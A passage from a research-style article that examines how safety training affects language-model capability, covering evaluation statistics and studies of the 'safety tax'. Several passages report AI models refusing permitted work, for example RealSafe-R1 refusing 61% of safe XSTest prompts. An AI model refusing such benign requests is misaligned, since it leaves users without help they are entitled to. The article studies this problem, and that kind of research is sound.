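- **Wrong answers:** 4 points × 0.94 = 3.8 points.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives a real example from SimpleQA. The first three columns are percentages of all questions, and the last is calculated from them.

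| Model | Not answered | Right | Wrong | Right when answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 52 | 22 | 26 | 46 |
| o4-mini | 1 | 24 | 75 | 24 |

The older model, o4-mini, had slightly higher accuracy, but it got three quarters of the questions wrong. The newer model left half of them unanswered, and when it did answer, it was right nearly twice as often as o4-mini.

The newer model mostly declined because it was unsure. Safety training adds another reason to decline, so evaluators should count "I don't know" and "I can't help with that" separately. Answers that the marking software can't read also need their own category, as in Bellibatlu and colleagues' records, because a change of format could otherwise be mistaken for caution.

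Some researchers delete refusals before calculating accuracy. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) did this for most of its tests. Of 14,000 medical questions, the original 70-billion-parameter Llama refused 633, a version trained to be warm refused 50, and one trained to be cold refused 710. The three accuracy figures therefore covered slightly different sets of questions. The study also identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I do not have", which can occur in a genuine answer.

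Deleting refusals from the results can also hide differences in how often each group is refused. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B refused prompts at different rates depending on the nationality they mentioned. A bias test that scores only the content of answers would miss this. The prompts that stood out concerned North Koreans, so some of the refusals may have been about sanctions.

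### Comparing the questions that both models answered

Accuracy on answered questions can stay at 70% after safety training even if the model has got worse. The figures from before and after training cover different questions, and the questions a model refuses may be unusually hard or easy.

On a test of 1,000 questions, a model might answer 980 and get 686 right before safety training. Afterwards, it answers 900 of those 980 and gets 630 right, refusing the other 80. How its accuracy on the 900 changed depends on how many of those 80 it originally got right.

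| Old model's right answers on the 80 | Old model on the shared 900 | New model on the shared 900 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (hard questions) | 74.4% | 70.0% | −4.4 points |
| 56 (typical questions) | 70.0% | 70.0% | 0 |
| 72 (easy questions) | 68.2% | 70.0% | +1.8 points |

In the top row, the new model does worse on the questions it still answers, but it has also stopped attempting many that the old model got wrong. These two effects cancel out. Comparing the models only on questions that both answered reveals the loss.

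This kind of selection may explain some high scores. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a multiple-choice test of Arctic science, ChatGPT Astra had the highest accuracy on the questions it answered, but it declined 63% of the questions that had a correct option. It may know more than the other models, or it may have answered only the questions that were easy for it.

The shared questions can't show whether the new model could have answered the ones it refuses. It refuses 100 of the full 1,000, so it might be able to answer anywhere from 630 to 730 correctly. The old model's range is 686 to 706. These ranges overlap, so the test can't show which model is more capable. Asking the refused questions in another form, such as multiple choice, or examining the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers could narrow the range.

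### Counting lost and gained answers

Suppose both models answer all 1,000 questions and the number of right answers falls from 700 to 690. Very different updates could produce this result.

| | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|
| Right before, wrong after (lost) | 25 | 160 |
| Wrong before, right after (gained) | 15 | 150 |
| Net change | −10 | −10 |
| Questions that changed | 40 (4%) | 310 (31%) |
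| 95% interval for the change in score | −2.2 to +0.2 points | −4.5 to +2.5 points |

The interval covers the true changes that would fit the results reasonably well, where "true" means the change over all questions of this kind. With $L$ lost answers, $G$ gained answers and $n$ questions, the standard error of the change is

$$\frac{\sqrt{L + G - (L-G)^2/n}}{n}$$

For update A, the standard error is √39.9 / 1,000, or about 0.63 points. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of −1.0. Update B has the same net change, but more individual results changed in each direction, so its interval is nearly three times as wide.

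Treating the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions would give an interval of about −5 to +3 points for both updates. This is much too wide for update A because it ignores the 960 questions on which nothing changed. For this reason, Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which brought these standard methods to language models, recommends comparing models question by question. It also advises developers to publish the standard errors of their scores. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

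A related test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, uses only the questions whose results changed. If training had no overall effect, each change would be as likely to be a loss as a gain. Under that assumption, the chance of at least 25 losses among update A's 40 changes is about 8%, and the chance of at least 160 among update B's 310 is about 30%. Neither drop is significant at the usual 5% threshold.

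Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues adapted this test to compressed models in *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026). Compressed models store numbers less precisely so that they need fewer computing resources to run. With about 20,000 questions, the adapted test could detect a drop of 0.3 points in a 70-billion-parameter model.

These calculations assume that the questions are independent. If a test asks one question in five wordings, a model that lacks the fact will probably miss all five. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) deals with this by treating all the wordings of a question as one unit. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes free software for these comparisons, Miller found that standard errors that account for such groups can be more than three times as large as those that assume independence.

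### How many answers change anyway

Researchers who study compression call an answer's change from right to wrong, or the reverse, a flip. Dutta and colleagues' *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that compressed models could keep almost the same accuracy as the original while many of their answers flipped. The number of flips rose with the KL divergence between the two models. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) tries to predict the flip rate from such a divergence, but the relationship varies with the text used to measure it.

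Singh has since measured the pattern across 1,707 public comparisons of compressed and original models. The typical share of flipped answers was about five times the typical change in accuracy. In 145 comparisons the two models had the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

An answer can flip even when the model hasn't changed. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B Instruct twice in exactly the same way, and 1.3% of answers flipped. Different software or hardware raised this to as much as 2.8%. These flips happen because computers round when they add numbers, and the order of addition can vary from run to run. The results then differ slightly, which sometimes changes the word the model picks.

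Flips are therefore a poor measure of harm on their own. Kübler and colleagues found that one compressed Llama flipped 8.7% of answers with no loss of accuracy, while another flipped 9.0% and lost 0.8 points. A rule rejecting any model with more than 5% flips would have rejected both. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) similarly found, across 11 types of update, that the rate of disagreement between old and new models did not rank the updates by how much harm they did.

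For safety training, the control copy is a more useful comparison. Suppose update B was safety training. If the control also lost 150 correct answers and gained 150, nearly all of the changes in B's answers would be a normal result of further training. If the control lost only 20 and gained 20, the safety data would have changed which questions the model gets right far more than the net loss of ten answers suggests.

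Guessing also causes flips. Harmon and colleagues' correction assumes that a model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, and that its guesses before and after training are unrelated. Under these assumptions, a model that went from 70% to 69% on four-option questions would lose about 31 answers in 1,000 by chance. Update A lost only 25, so the correction would estimate its forgetting as zero. But a model that has barely changed will probably repeat its earlier guesses, so the correction can hide real losses when the update is small.

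Asking each question several times helps separate lasting changes from random ones. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compared successive versions of Llama and Qwen with 7 to 8 billion parameters. After allowing for random variation, performance had changed on 21% of questions for Llama and 28% for Qwen, with both gains and losses. Asking each question only once missed 42% of these changes. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) reports that single answers also wrongly flagged a quarter of the unchanged questions as changed. *Beyond the Mean* recommends at least three answers per question.

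Repeating each question also narrows the interval for the overall change. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) separately measured the uncertainty due to the choice of questions and the uncertainty due to variation in a model's answers. When models answered the same questions, the variation in their answers usually contributed more. A developer with a fixed set of questions can therefore learn a lot by asking them again.

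### Setting a margin in advance

It would be misleading to report that safety training had "no significant effect" on accuracy in Update A. The drop was not statistically significant, but the interval reaches −2.2 points, so the results are compatible with a loss of 2 points. On a test of ten questions, even a fall from seven right answers to three would not be significant.

To show that a model is still good enough, the developer has to decide beforehand how large a loss would be acceptable, which is called the non-inferiority margin. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives a simple rule that the entire 95% interval for the change must lie above the margin. Equivalence is a stricter claim because it also rules out a large gain. Non-inferiority is usually enough for utility, since it is not a problem if safety training also improves a skill such as algebra.

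With a margin of 2 points, the results look like this:

| Result | 95% interval | Significant drop? | Loss of 2 points ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update A, 1,000 questions | −2.2 to +0.2 | No | No |
| Update B, 1,000 questions | −4.5 to +2.5 | No | No |
| Update A's rates, 4,000 questions | −1.6 to −0.4 | Yes | Yes |

In the bottom row, the drop is real but small enough to accept. For example, on *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, four models did detectably better in one language than in the other, but by at most 4.8 points, well within the margin of 10 that the researchers had chosen.

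The margin should reflect what the model is for. A loss of 2 points might be acceptable in a writing assistant but not in a tool that checks drug doses. Developers also have to set the margin before they see the results, because a developer who has already seen a loss of 2.2 points can easily persuade themselves that 3 is reasonable. Singh checked 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original and found none that used a numerical margin set in advance.

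The margin and the expected flip rate $f$ determine how many questions the test needs. With a margin $m$, and assuming that the true change is zero, the number is about

$$n = \frac{6.18 \, f}{m^2}$$

For a margin of 2 points, this gives about 620 questions if 4% of answers flip and 4,800 if 31% do. Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions needed. A true loss of 1 point has the same effect, because it leaves only 1 point of the margin. That is why 1,000 questions were too few for update A.

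With a 90% interval, the number of questions from the formula gives an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority. With the stricter 95% interval used above, the chance is about 70%, and raising it to 80% would take about a quarter more questions. Singh uses the formula for equivalence with a 90% interval, but the chance of success is then about 60%, because the result has to fall between a lower and an upper limit.

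Using flip rates typical of compression, Singh calculates that a margin of 2 points requires 2,164 questions on MMLU, 1,184 on GSM8K and 800 on IFEval. MMLU has far more than it needs and GSM8K has just enough, but IFEval has only about 500 prompts, so one run can support a margin of about 2.5 points at best, even under these favourable assumptions. Safety training may flip more answers than compression does, so a developer should measure the flip rate in a small trial before relying on these figures.

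Using several tests also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a developer checks 20 unrelated abilities for a significant drop, each at the 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Kübler and colleagues offer ways to combine the results. Pooling all the questions works best when the damage is spread across many abilities, while a test based on the worst result works best when the damage is confined to one.

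When every ability must stay within its margin, one failure is enough to reject the claim that training preserved the model's abilities. This avoids false reassurance but makes the claim harder to establish. If each of ten independent tests has an 80% chance of passing when nothing has changed, all ten will pass only 11% of the time. To improve those odds, the developer needs larger tests or wider margins, and has to choose between them before training begins.

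## Whether safety training lowers capability

Published results range from a loss of about two thirds of a model's reasoning accuracy to no measurable loss. The biggest losses occur in reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. The clearest cases of little or no loss are ordinary assistants that learned refusals as part of a much larger mixture of training data.

### A loss of half the accuracy

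In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained all the weights of s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model built on a Qwen assistant with 32 billion parameters. They did this separately with two datasets, each with 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals, and made five passes through the data each time. In the dataset they call DirectRefusal, the thinking before every refusal is the same sentence, "I should not answer this question!" The other is a sample from SafeChain, a public dataset in which the model reasons at length about each request.

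In the table, AIME24 is a mathematics competition, and the last column gives the percentage of 1,000 harmful questions that got a harmful reply.

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen assistant, before it learned to reason | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
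| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

The drop in performance after DirectRefusal is far too large to be chance. The model solved 214 fewer of the 500 MATH-500 problems, and on all three tests it scored lower than the assistant had before reasoning training.

The loss after SafeChain is less certain. The model's average fell by 7.1 points, but almost half of that came from AIME24, where the fall from 40% to 30% is only three problems out of 30. The average gives each test equal weight. If each question has equal weight instead, the model went from 586 correct answers out of 728 to 548, a drop of 5.2 points. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions gives a 95% interval for the change of about −9.5 to −1.0 points, so some loss is likely. That interval doesn't account for variation between training runs.

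The experiment can't show that learning to refuse caused the loss, because DirectRefusal also trained the model to think for only one sentence. A reasoning model gets much of its accuracy from thinking at length, so a habit of stopping early could sharply lower its accuracy in mathematics even if the short thinking had nothing to do with refusal. Huang and colleagues did not train a control model on harmless questions with equally short thinking. They also don't report how long the model thought about the mathematics problems after training, or how many it refused.

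Huang and colleagues repeated the GPQA test with two other reasoning models of the same size. DirectRefusal lowered each model's score by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered the score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B only from 55.6 to 54.5, a difference of two questions. Huang and colleagues suggest that this loss was small because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain replies, so they were close to this model's own style. But SafeChain also improved safety less, reducing harmful replies only from 50.7% to 42.1%. The other model, LIMO-32B, got 16 fewer GPQA questions right after SafeChain and became no safer, with harmful replies rising slightly from 29.5% to 30.5%.

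Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, later repeated the training of s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal with the same learning rate and number of passes. The GPQA score again fell to 35.4, but MATH-500 fell only to 74.4, compared with 48.8 in the first study. The papers share an author and the recipes look the same, so the 26-point gap probably comes from differences in testing or from chance in training. The loss was large in both studies, but its exact size is uncertain.

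### Studies that found little or no loss

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on their full supervised fine-tuning mixture of 939,000 prompts and again without the safety data. The safety data made up about 111,000 of the prompts, or 12%, and taught the model to handle harmful requests and others that it should decline.

| Test | With safety data | Without |
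|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 62.1 | 62.0 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 76.9 |
| MATH | 31.5 | 32.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 86.2 | 84.5 |
| IFEval | 72.8 | 71.0 |
| Average of all 11 ability tests | 57.1 | 56.5 |
| Safety | 93.1 | 74.7 |

Lambert and colleagues concluded that the safety data was generally "orthogonal" to the rest of the training mixture. The overall averages they report, 60.1 and 58.0, include the safety score, so the averages in the table leave it out. The remaining difference of about half a point is close to noise, since the overall average varied by 0.3 points when they trained the full mixture with five different random seeds. They kept the best of those runs, which gives the version with safety data a slight advantage.

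The ablation has two weaknesses. Removing the safety examples without replacing them also shortened training by 12%, and the model trained without them still scored 74.7 on safety, perhaps because some of the ordinary conversations already contained refusals. The experiment therefore measures how much capability a model loses when developers add more refusals to a broad mixture, as many now do.

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, had found much the same with an older model. They added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general ones and trained LLaMA 7B on each mixture using LoRA. Adding 2,000 safety examples lowered the score from 77.2 to 77.1 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, from 34.8 to 34.6 on OpenBookQA, which tests elementary science, and from 79.7 to 79.3 on PIQA, which tests everyday physical common sense. Scores showed no trend with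 smaller amounts of safety data either.

These tests ask a model to choose between a few given answers, so they would miss damage to long reasoning. The LoRA updates were also very small, with rank 4 in only two kinds of weight matrix. Bianchi and colleagues didn't try more than 2,000 safety examples, and they are certain that some larger number would harm the model.

*SafeChain* (2025) reported that training reasoning models on its dataset made them safer and even improved their reasoning on some tests. The full dataset has about 40,000 examples, with replies written by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. Later studies mostly contradict the claim about reasoning. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) together report seven comparisons. Training on SafeChain lowered the average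 reasoning score by between 1.4 and 12.7 points in six of them and raised it by 0.2 points in the seventh.

The other project, RealSafe-R1, also trained its model on safety reasoning taken from an existing reasoning model. The paper's title describes safety "without compromising reasoning capability". Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *SAVeR²* that RealSafe-R1 refused 61% of the safe prompts in XSTest, compared with 3% for a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model without the safety training. A model that refuses so many safe prompts could be much less useful even if its mathematics scores stayed the same.

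### Refusals in the model's own words

These disagreements may arise because the damage depends on how unlikely the original model was to write the refusals it is trained on. Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting increases with the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task. They also proved that a simplified form of RL, in which each reply scores 1 or 0, ends at the model closest to the original among those that always score 1.

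For example, suppose a model has four possible replies to a harmful request:

| Reply | Original model | Closest model that always refuses | Model trained on one fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful help | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0 |
| "Sorry, no" | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0 |
| "I should not answer this question!" | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1 |

To get the third column, remove the harmful reply and divide the other probabilities by their total, 0.20. With the new model first, the KL divergence from the original is

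$$\log \frac{1}{0.20} \approx 1.6$$

SFT on the fixed sentence puts all the probability on a reply that the original model gave 1% of the time, which gives

$$\log \frac{1}{0.01} \approx 4.6$$

Both models now refuse every time, but the second has moved much further from the original and should forget more. The distance also depends on how often the original model refused. If it refused only once in a thousand attempts, even the closest model that always refuses would have a divergence of 6.9, and RL would rarely sample a refusal to reward. Teaching a helpful-only model to refuse could therefore cause more forgetting than strengthening refusals that a model already gives.

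Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether RL protects old skills because it uses the model's own replies or because it learns from wrong replies as well as right ones. On science questions, a method that used only the model's own correct replies preserved old skills about as well as RL. A method that learned from right and wrong replies written by others forgot about as much as SFT. In their small image experiment, SFT on data from an RL-trained model also matched RL. This suggests that a developer could get much of the benefit without RL by choosing better replies to train on.

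For safety training, Xie and colleagues asked the model they were about to train to restate each refusal and its reasoning in its own words, then used the results for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They kept the original text where the rewrite exceeded 5,000 tokens or commented on the instructions. The table shows the results for s1.1-7B, which initially averaged 57.8 on reasoning and 38.3 on safety. STAR-1 contains 1,000 examples that reason from written policies, and R1-ACT contains 959 that follow a fixed three-step assessment.

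| Dataset | Reasoning, original wording | Reasoning, rewritten | Safety, original wording | Safety, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |

Rewriting recovered 77% of the loss for DirectRefusal but only 20% for STAR-1. Familiar wording may be only part of the reason. A model that restates a one-sentence thought in its own words will probably also make it longer, so the rewritten data may have done less to teach short thinking. STAR-1 already contained careful reasoning, which would explain why rewriting it helped so little. Rewriting the examples without changing their length would separate the effect of wording from the effect of length.

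Xie and colleagues also found that reasoning accuracy fell as the trained model's answers to mathematics problems became less like the original model's. This is weaker evidence than the divergence Shenfeld and colleagues measured on the new task. If a model's reasoning ends after one sentence, its answers will be both different and wrong, so the similarity score may just be another measure of the damage.

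In their experiments, increasing the number of DirectRefusal examples from 100 to 600 lowered reasoning accuracy from 56.6% to 16.4%. Ten examples raised the average safety score from 38.3 to 89.3, and 1,000 raised it to 99.5. Most of the examples may therefore have harmed reasoning much more than they improved safety. Training on only ten is still not a good approach, because the resulting model also refused about half of the safe prompts in XSTest.

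In one setting, Xie and colleagues found no loss in reasoning. When they trained on the rewritten data using QLoRA, a form of LoRA that needs less memory, the safety average rose to 98.7 and the reasoning average to 59.2.

### Correcting replies as the model writes them

Rewritten replies are still fixed before training starts, and as the model changes, they can drift away from what it would now write. Fu and colleagues avoid this by having the model write new replies throughout training, a method they call OPSA. Each step works as follows:

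1. The model in training, called the student, replies to a prompt.
2. A frozen copy of the original model, called the teacher, reads the same prompt with an added instruction. For a harmful prompt the instruction tells it to refuse, and for a harmless one to help.
3. At every token of the student's reply, training moves the student's probabilities for the next token towards the teacher's.

In its basic form, the loss for one reply is

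$$\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid \text{instruction, prompt, reply so far}) \,\|\, P_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid \text{prompt, reply so far})\big)$$

where $t$ runs over the tokens. In practice, they give equal weight to both orders of the KL divergence. Where teacher and student already agree, there is almost nothing to correct. On harmful prompts they disagree most in the first ten tokens, where the model commits itself to helping or refusing, so the updates concentrate there.

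The method works only if the instruction changes the teacher's behaviour. Fu and colleagues wrote 30 candidate instructions and measured how often each one turned an unsafe reply into a safe one. For three models, they trained students with instructions that succeeded 9% to 78% of the time, and the more effective instructions produced safer students.

The table compares OPSA with SFT on SafeChain's replies and with ThinkSafe, which uses SFT on replies the model itself wrote before training. All three methods trained all the weights. The table gives the change in average score on five tests, two of them on programming, and the last column excludes those two.

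| Model | SafeChain | ThinkSafe | OPSA | OPSA, without programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | −12.7 | −7.4 | −3.7 | −5.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | −5.1 | −3.6 | +0.6 | −2.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | +0.2 | −0.7 | +2.5 | −1.1 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | −1.4 | −3.6 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| R1-Distill 8B | −3.5 | −1.9 | −1.2 | −0.6 |
| Mean | −4.5 | −3.5 | −0.4 | −2.1 |

Training on the model's own replies instead of another model's recovered about one point on average, and generating new ones during training recovered about three more. The order of the three methods fits the KL divergence explanation. But OPSA also replaces the fixed target text with a correction at every token, so the experiment can't show how much of its benefit comes from the new replies.

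The averages also make OPSA look better than it is. Qwen3 8B's score on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, rose from 82.9 to 93.3 after OPSA and almost as much after SafeChain. Training on refusals is unlikely to teach programming, so it may have changed how the model formatted its code or how long its answers were. On mathematics and science alone, all five models scored slightly lower after OPSA, though still 2.3 points higher on average than after ThinkSafe.

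### Whether reinforcement learning avoids the loss

Jia and colleagues compared SFT on three safety datasets with RL on the prompts from one of them, STAR-1. The RL used a separate reward model to score replies and included a KL penalty. The reasoning scores below are averages over GPQA, MATH-500 and two years of the AIME competition. The refusal columns give the percentage of risky requests refused on AIR-Bench, a safety test based on regulations and company policies.

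| Training | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, reasoning | Refusals | Qwen3-8B, reasoning | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 26 | 67.7 | 40 |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 50.6 | 41 | 59.9 | 43 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 52.7 | 25 | 64.7 | 29 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 54.5 | 59 | 68.1 | 51 |
| RL on STAR-1 prompts | 55.9 | 66 | 68.5 | 58 |

The choice of dataset mattered more than the choice between SFT and RL. SFT on STAR-1 left average reasoning intact, while SFT on R2D-R1 lowered Qwen3-8B's average by almost 8 points and improved its safety less. Replacing SFT with RL on the STAR-1 prompts added only 1.4 points in one model and 0.4 in the other. RL did have the best results in both models, and Jia and colleagues present their findings as a case for it.

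*SAVeR²* is less favourable to RL. As a comparison for their own method, Sun, Liu and colleagues trained distilled DeepSeek-R1 models using two common RL algorithms, PPO and GRPO, with a reward only for being safe. The average over five tests fell in every case:

| Model size | PPO | GRPO | SFT on STAR-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | −1.9 | −1.7 | −2.5 |
| 7 billion | −3.4 | −3.8 | −4.0 |
| 14 billion | −1.1 | −0.9 | −4.7 |

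The 7-billion-parameter model is the same one that lost nothing from RL in *Beyond SFT*. The choice of tests may explain much of the difference between the two results, because *Beyond SFT* did not test programming. After PPO, the model's MATH-500 score fell only from 92.8 to 92.2, but its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8 to 31.3.

Sun, Liu and colleagues propose a method that adds ordinary mathematics, programming and general problems to the RL. It also uses a projection similar to OGPSA's, but only when the safety and reasoning gradients conflict. With this method, the average changed by +1.5, −0.7 and +0.5 points. They say this effectively eliminates the safety tax, but the 7-billion-parameter model's LiveCodeBench score still fell to 33.7. The added problems could also have offset damage from the safety training. A control without the safety data would show whether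 they did.

They also applied the method to DeepSeek-R1 itself, which has 671 billion parameters. Its MMLU score fell from 86.6 to 85.3. They report no other general ability score for it, so we can conclude little about the effect on reasoning at that size.

### One dataset, different losses

The results for SFT on STAR-1 depend greatly on the training recipe and the tests. The averages below cover different tests, so only the changes are comparable.

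| Study | Model | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | 57.8 | 40.7 | −17.1 |
| Sun, Liu and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.5 | 61.5 | −4.0 |
| Jia and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.5 | 54.5 | 0.0 |
| Jia and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 67.7 | 68.1 | +0.5 |

All four models learned from the same refusals, so learning to refuse cannot by itself explain why one lost 17 points and two lost nothing. One likely cause is the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. Xie and colleagues made five passes through the data at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, the same rate Huang and colleagues had used. Jia and colleagues also made five passes, but at a rate ten times lower. *Tülu 3* used the lower rate too, for its 8-billion-parameter model.

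How well the data fits the model may matter too. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the STAR-1 replies, and Jia and colleagues found that the distilled DeepSeek model assigned this text a higher probability than IBM's Granite model did. The same SFT raised the DeepSeek model's average safety score by 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, but Granite's by only 0.02. Qwen3-8B also kept its reasoning ability, though it isn't a distilled DeepSeek model, so fit can't explain everything.

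The tests probably exaggerate the largest loss. Xie and colleagues allowed each model 5,000 tokens for its thinking and answer, while Jia and colleagues allowed 32,000. Xie and colleagues' setup also gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a score of 19.2 on MATH-500, where Mou and colleagues measured 71.2. After training on R1-ACT, s1.1-7B scored 4.3% on MMLU-Pro, below the roughly 10% expected from guessing, so many of its answers must have been missing, cut off or in a format the grader couldn't read. Some of the measured loss is therefore probably a change in how the model answers, which would still inconvenience users but would be easier to repair than a loss of reasoning ability.

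### What would settle the dispute

A direct test would start with a reasoning model saved before it had learned to refuse and train it separately on four datasets of equal size:

- refusals after one sentence of thinking
- refusals after long thinking
- answers to harmless questions after one sentence of thinking
- answers to harmless questions after long thinking

If training on short reasoning about harmless questions lowered mathematical ability as much as training on short refusals, the large loss in *Safety Tax* would have little to do with safety. If refusals lowered it more than harmless answers of the same length, the extra loss would come from learning to refuse. Researchers could then repeat the comparison with training replies written by the model itself and by another model, and at a higher and a lower learning rate. They should compare versions that refuse new harmful requests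 equally well. The tests should include programming, allow enough tokens for long reasoning, and record how long the model reasons.

The experiment also needs larger models, because the effect of size is unclear. In the Qwen3 models that Fu and colleagues tested, the loss from SFT shrank as the models grew. In the DeepSeek models that Sun, Liu and colleagues trained on STAR-1, the loss grew from 2.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 4.7 at 14 billion. Apart from the single MMLU score for DeepSeek-R1, all these experiments used models of at most 32 billion parameters. The companies that build the largest models could run the most direct test by comparing a checkpoint from just before safety training with one from just after.

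## Whether knowledge is erased or only withheld

If a model stops answering the polonium question after safety training, the training may have erased its knowledge of the half-life, or the model may still have that knowledge but withhold it. Withheld knowledge satisfies the condition on stored knowledge, because a different prompt or a little more training can bring it back. Some developers delete dangerous knowledge on purpose, but the question here is whether ordinary safety training also erases facts by accident.

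### Reading the probabilities behind a refusal

Before a model writes the first token of a reply, it calculates a probability for every token it could write. If it is about to refuse, most of the probability goes to words like "I" or "Sorry", but a little goes to tokens that would begin a real answer. Anyone who can see these probabilities can work out which answer the model would have favoured.

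Suppose a survey question asks for a number from 1 to 4 and the model refuses. It gave the four numbers only 4% of the probability between them: 0.2%, 0.4%, 1.0% and 2.4%. Dividing each by 4% gives 5%, 10%, 25% and 60%, which average out at 3.4 on the scale. If people in the survey averaged 3.1, the hidden answer is off by 0.3 on a scale that is 3 points wide, and its score is

$$1 - \frac{|3.4 - 3.1|}{4 - 1} = 0.90$$

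*How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to 26 models. The researchers asked the models how people in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa would answer 864 questions from two large opinion surveys. They classed 29 of the questions as sensitive, meaning that safety training often targets their subjects, such as domestic violence, religious tolerance and the acceptance of gay people.

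On these 29 questions, the distributions behind refusals scored 0.718, while the answers the models gave scored 0.690. The hidden distributions scored higher in 19 of the 23 models that had some training after the base stage. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that the models had already formed a fairly accurate answer and that safety training blocked it. They also found that reducing refusal inside a model released answers it had withheld.

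The training history of OLMo-32B supports the same conclusion. The last column shows the score of the model's answers to the sensitive questions it did not refuse.

| Stage | Refused | Score of answers given |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.5% | 0.477 |
| After SFT | 9.3% | 0.599 |
| After DPO | 18.6% | 0.670 |
| After RL | 35.7% | 0.667 |

Refusals nearly quadrupled after SFT, and the remaining answers did not get worse. The rise is smaller when measured from the base model, which already refused a fifth of the questions. The last column also covers different questions at each stage, so the model could have been refusing the ones it would have got wrong. For the smaller OLMo-7B, Zahraei and colleagues checked for this by scoring only the items that all four versions answered. The score still rose, from 0.513 for the base model to 0.581 after DPO.

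### How much the survey result shows

The gap between 0.718 and 0.690 is small, equivalent to less than a tenth of a point on a four-point scale. The paper reports a p-value below 10⁻¹³ for this gap in one place and 0.025 in another. The larger p-value is more believable because the replies all concern the same 29 questions, and counting each reply as independent evidence would tend to produce the smaller one.

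The two scores also come from different questions. Models may refuse most often where public opinion is lopsided and easy to predict, in which case the hidden answers would score higher because the questions are easier. The scoring may also favour hidden answers, because each one is an average and can be 3.1, while a model that answers has to pick 3 or 4. Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because it should give the same advantage on the 788 moderately sensitive questions, where the gap did not appear.

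Three language models rated all 864 questions for sensitivity, which produced a wider set of 222 that included the original 29. The gap in average scores was zero on this set, although the full distributions behind refusals were still somewhat closer to the survey results. Zahraei and colleagues take this to mean that the effect is limited to the subjects that safety training directly targets, but it could equally mean that the result depends on which questions the researchers chose.

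The refusal labels were also noisy. Human annotators found a real answer in 27% of 500 replies that the automatic judge had counted as refusals. Excluding such replies made the gap slightly larger, so these errors don't explain it.

A more serious problem is that the hidden distributions changed only slightly with the country named in the prompt. If the model knew how Algerians' views differ from Iranians', they should have changed more. Much of what the refusals withhold may be a general expectation about the region.

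Even a perfect result from the study would apply only to opinions. No stored fact corresponds to "the average Jordanian would say 3.1", and a model can estimate that figure well from many loosely related texts. The half-life of polonium-210, by contrast, is a single number that the model either has stored or hasn't. The study makes it plausible that refusals can hide information, but it can't show that safety training leaves individual facts intact.

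### Comparing the inside of a model across stages

Another approach is to look for the facts themselves. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base models with the assistants that developers had made from them, mainly Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They located facts with a swapping procedure:

1. Give the model a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", ask whether it is true, and record the activations at every layer and token.
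2. Give it a matching false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France".
3. Run the false statement again, but replace the activations at one layer and token with those from the true statement.
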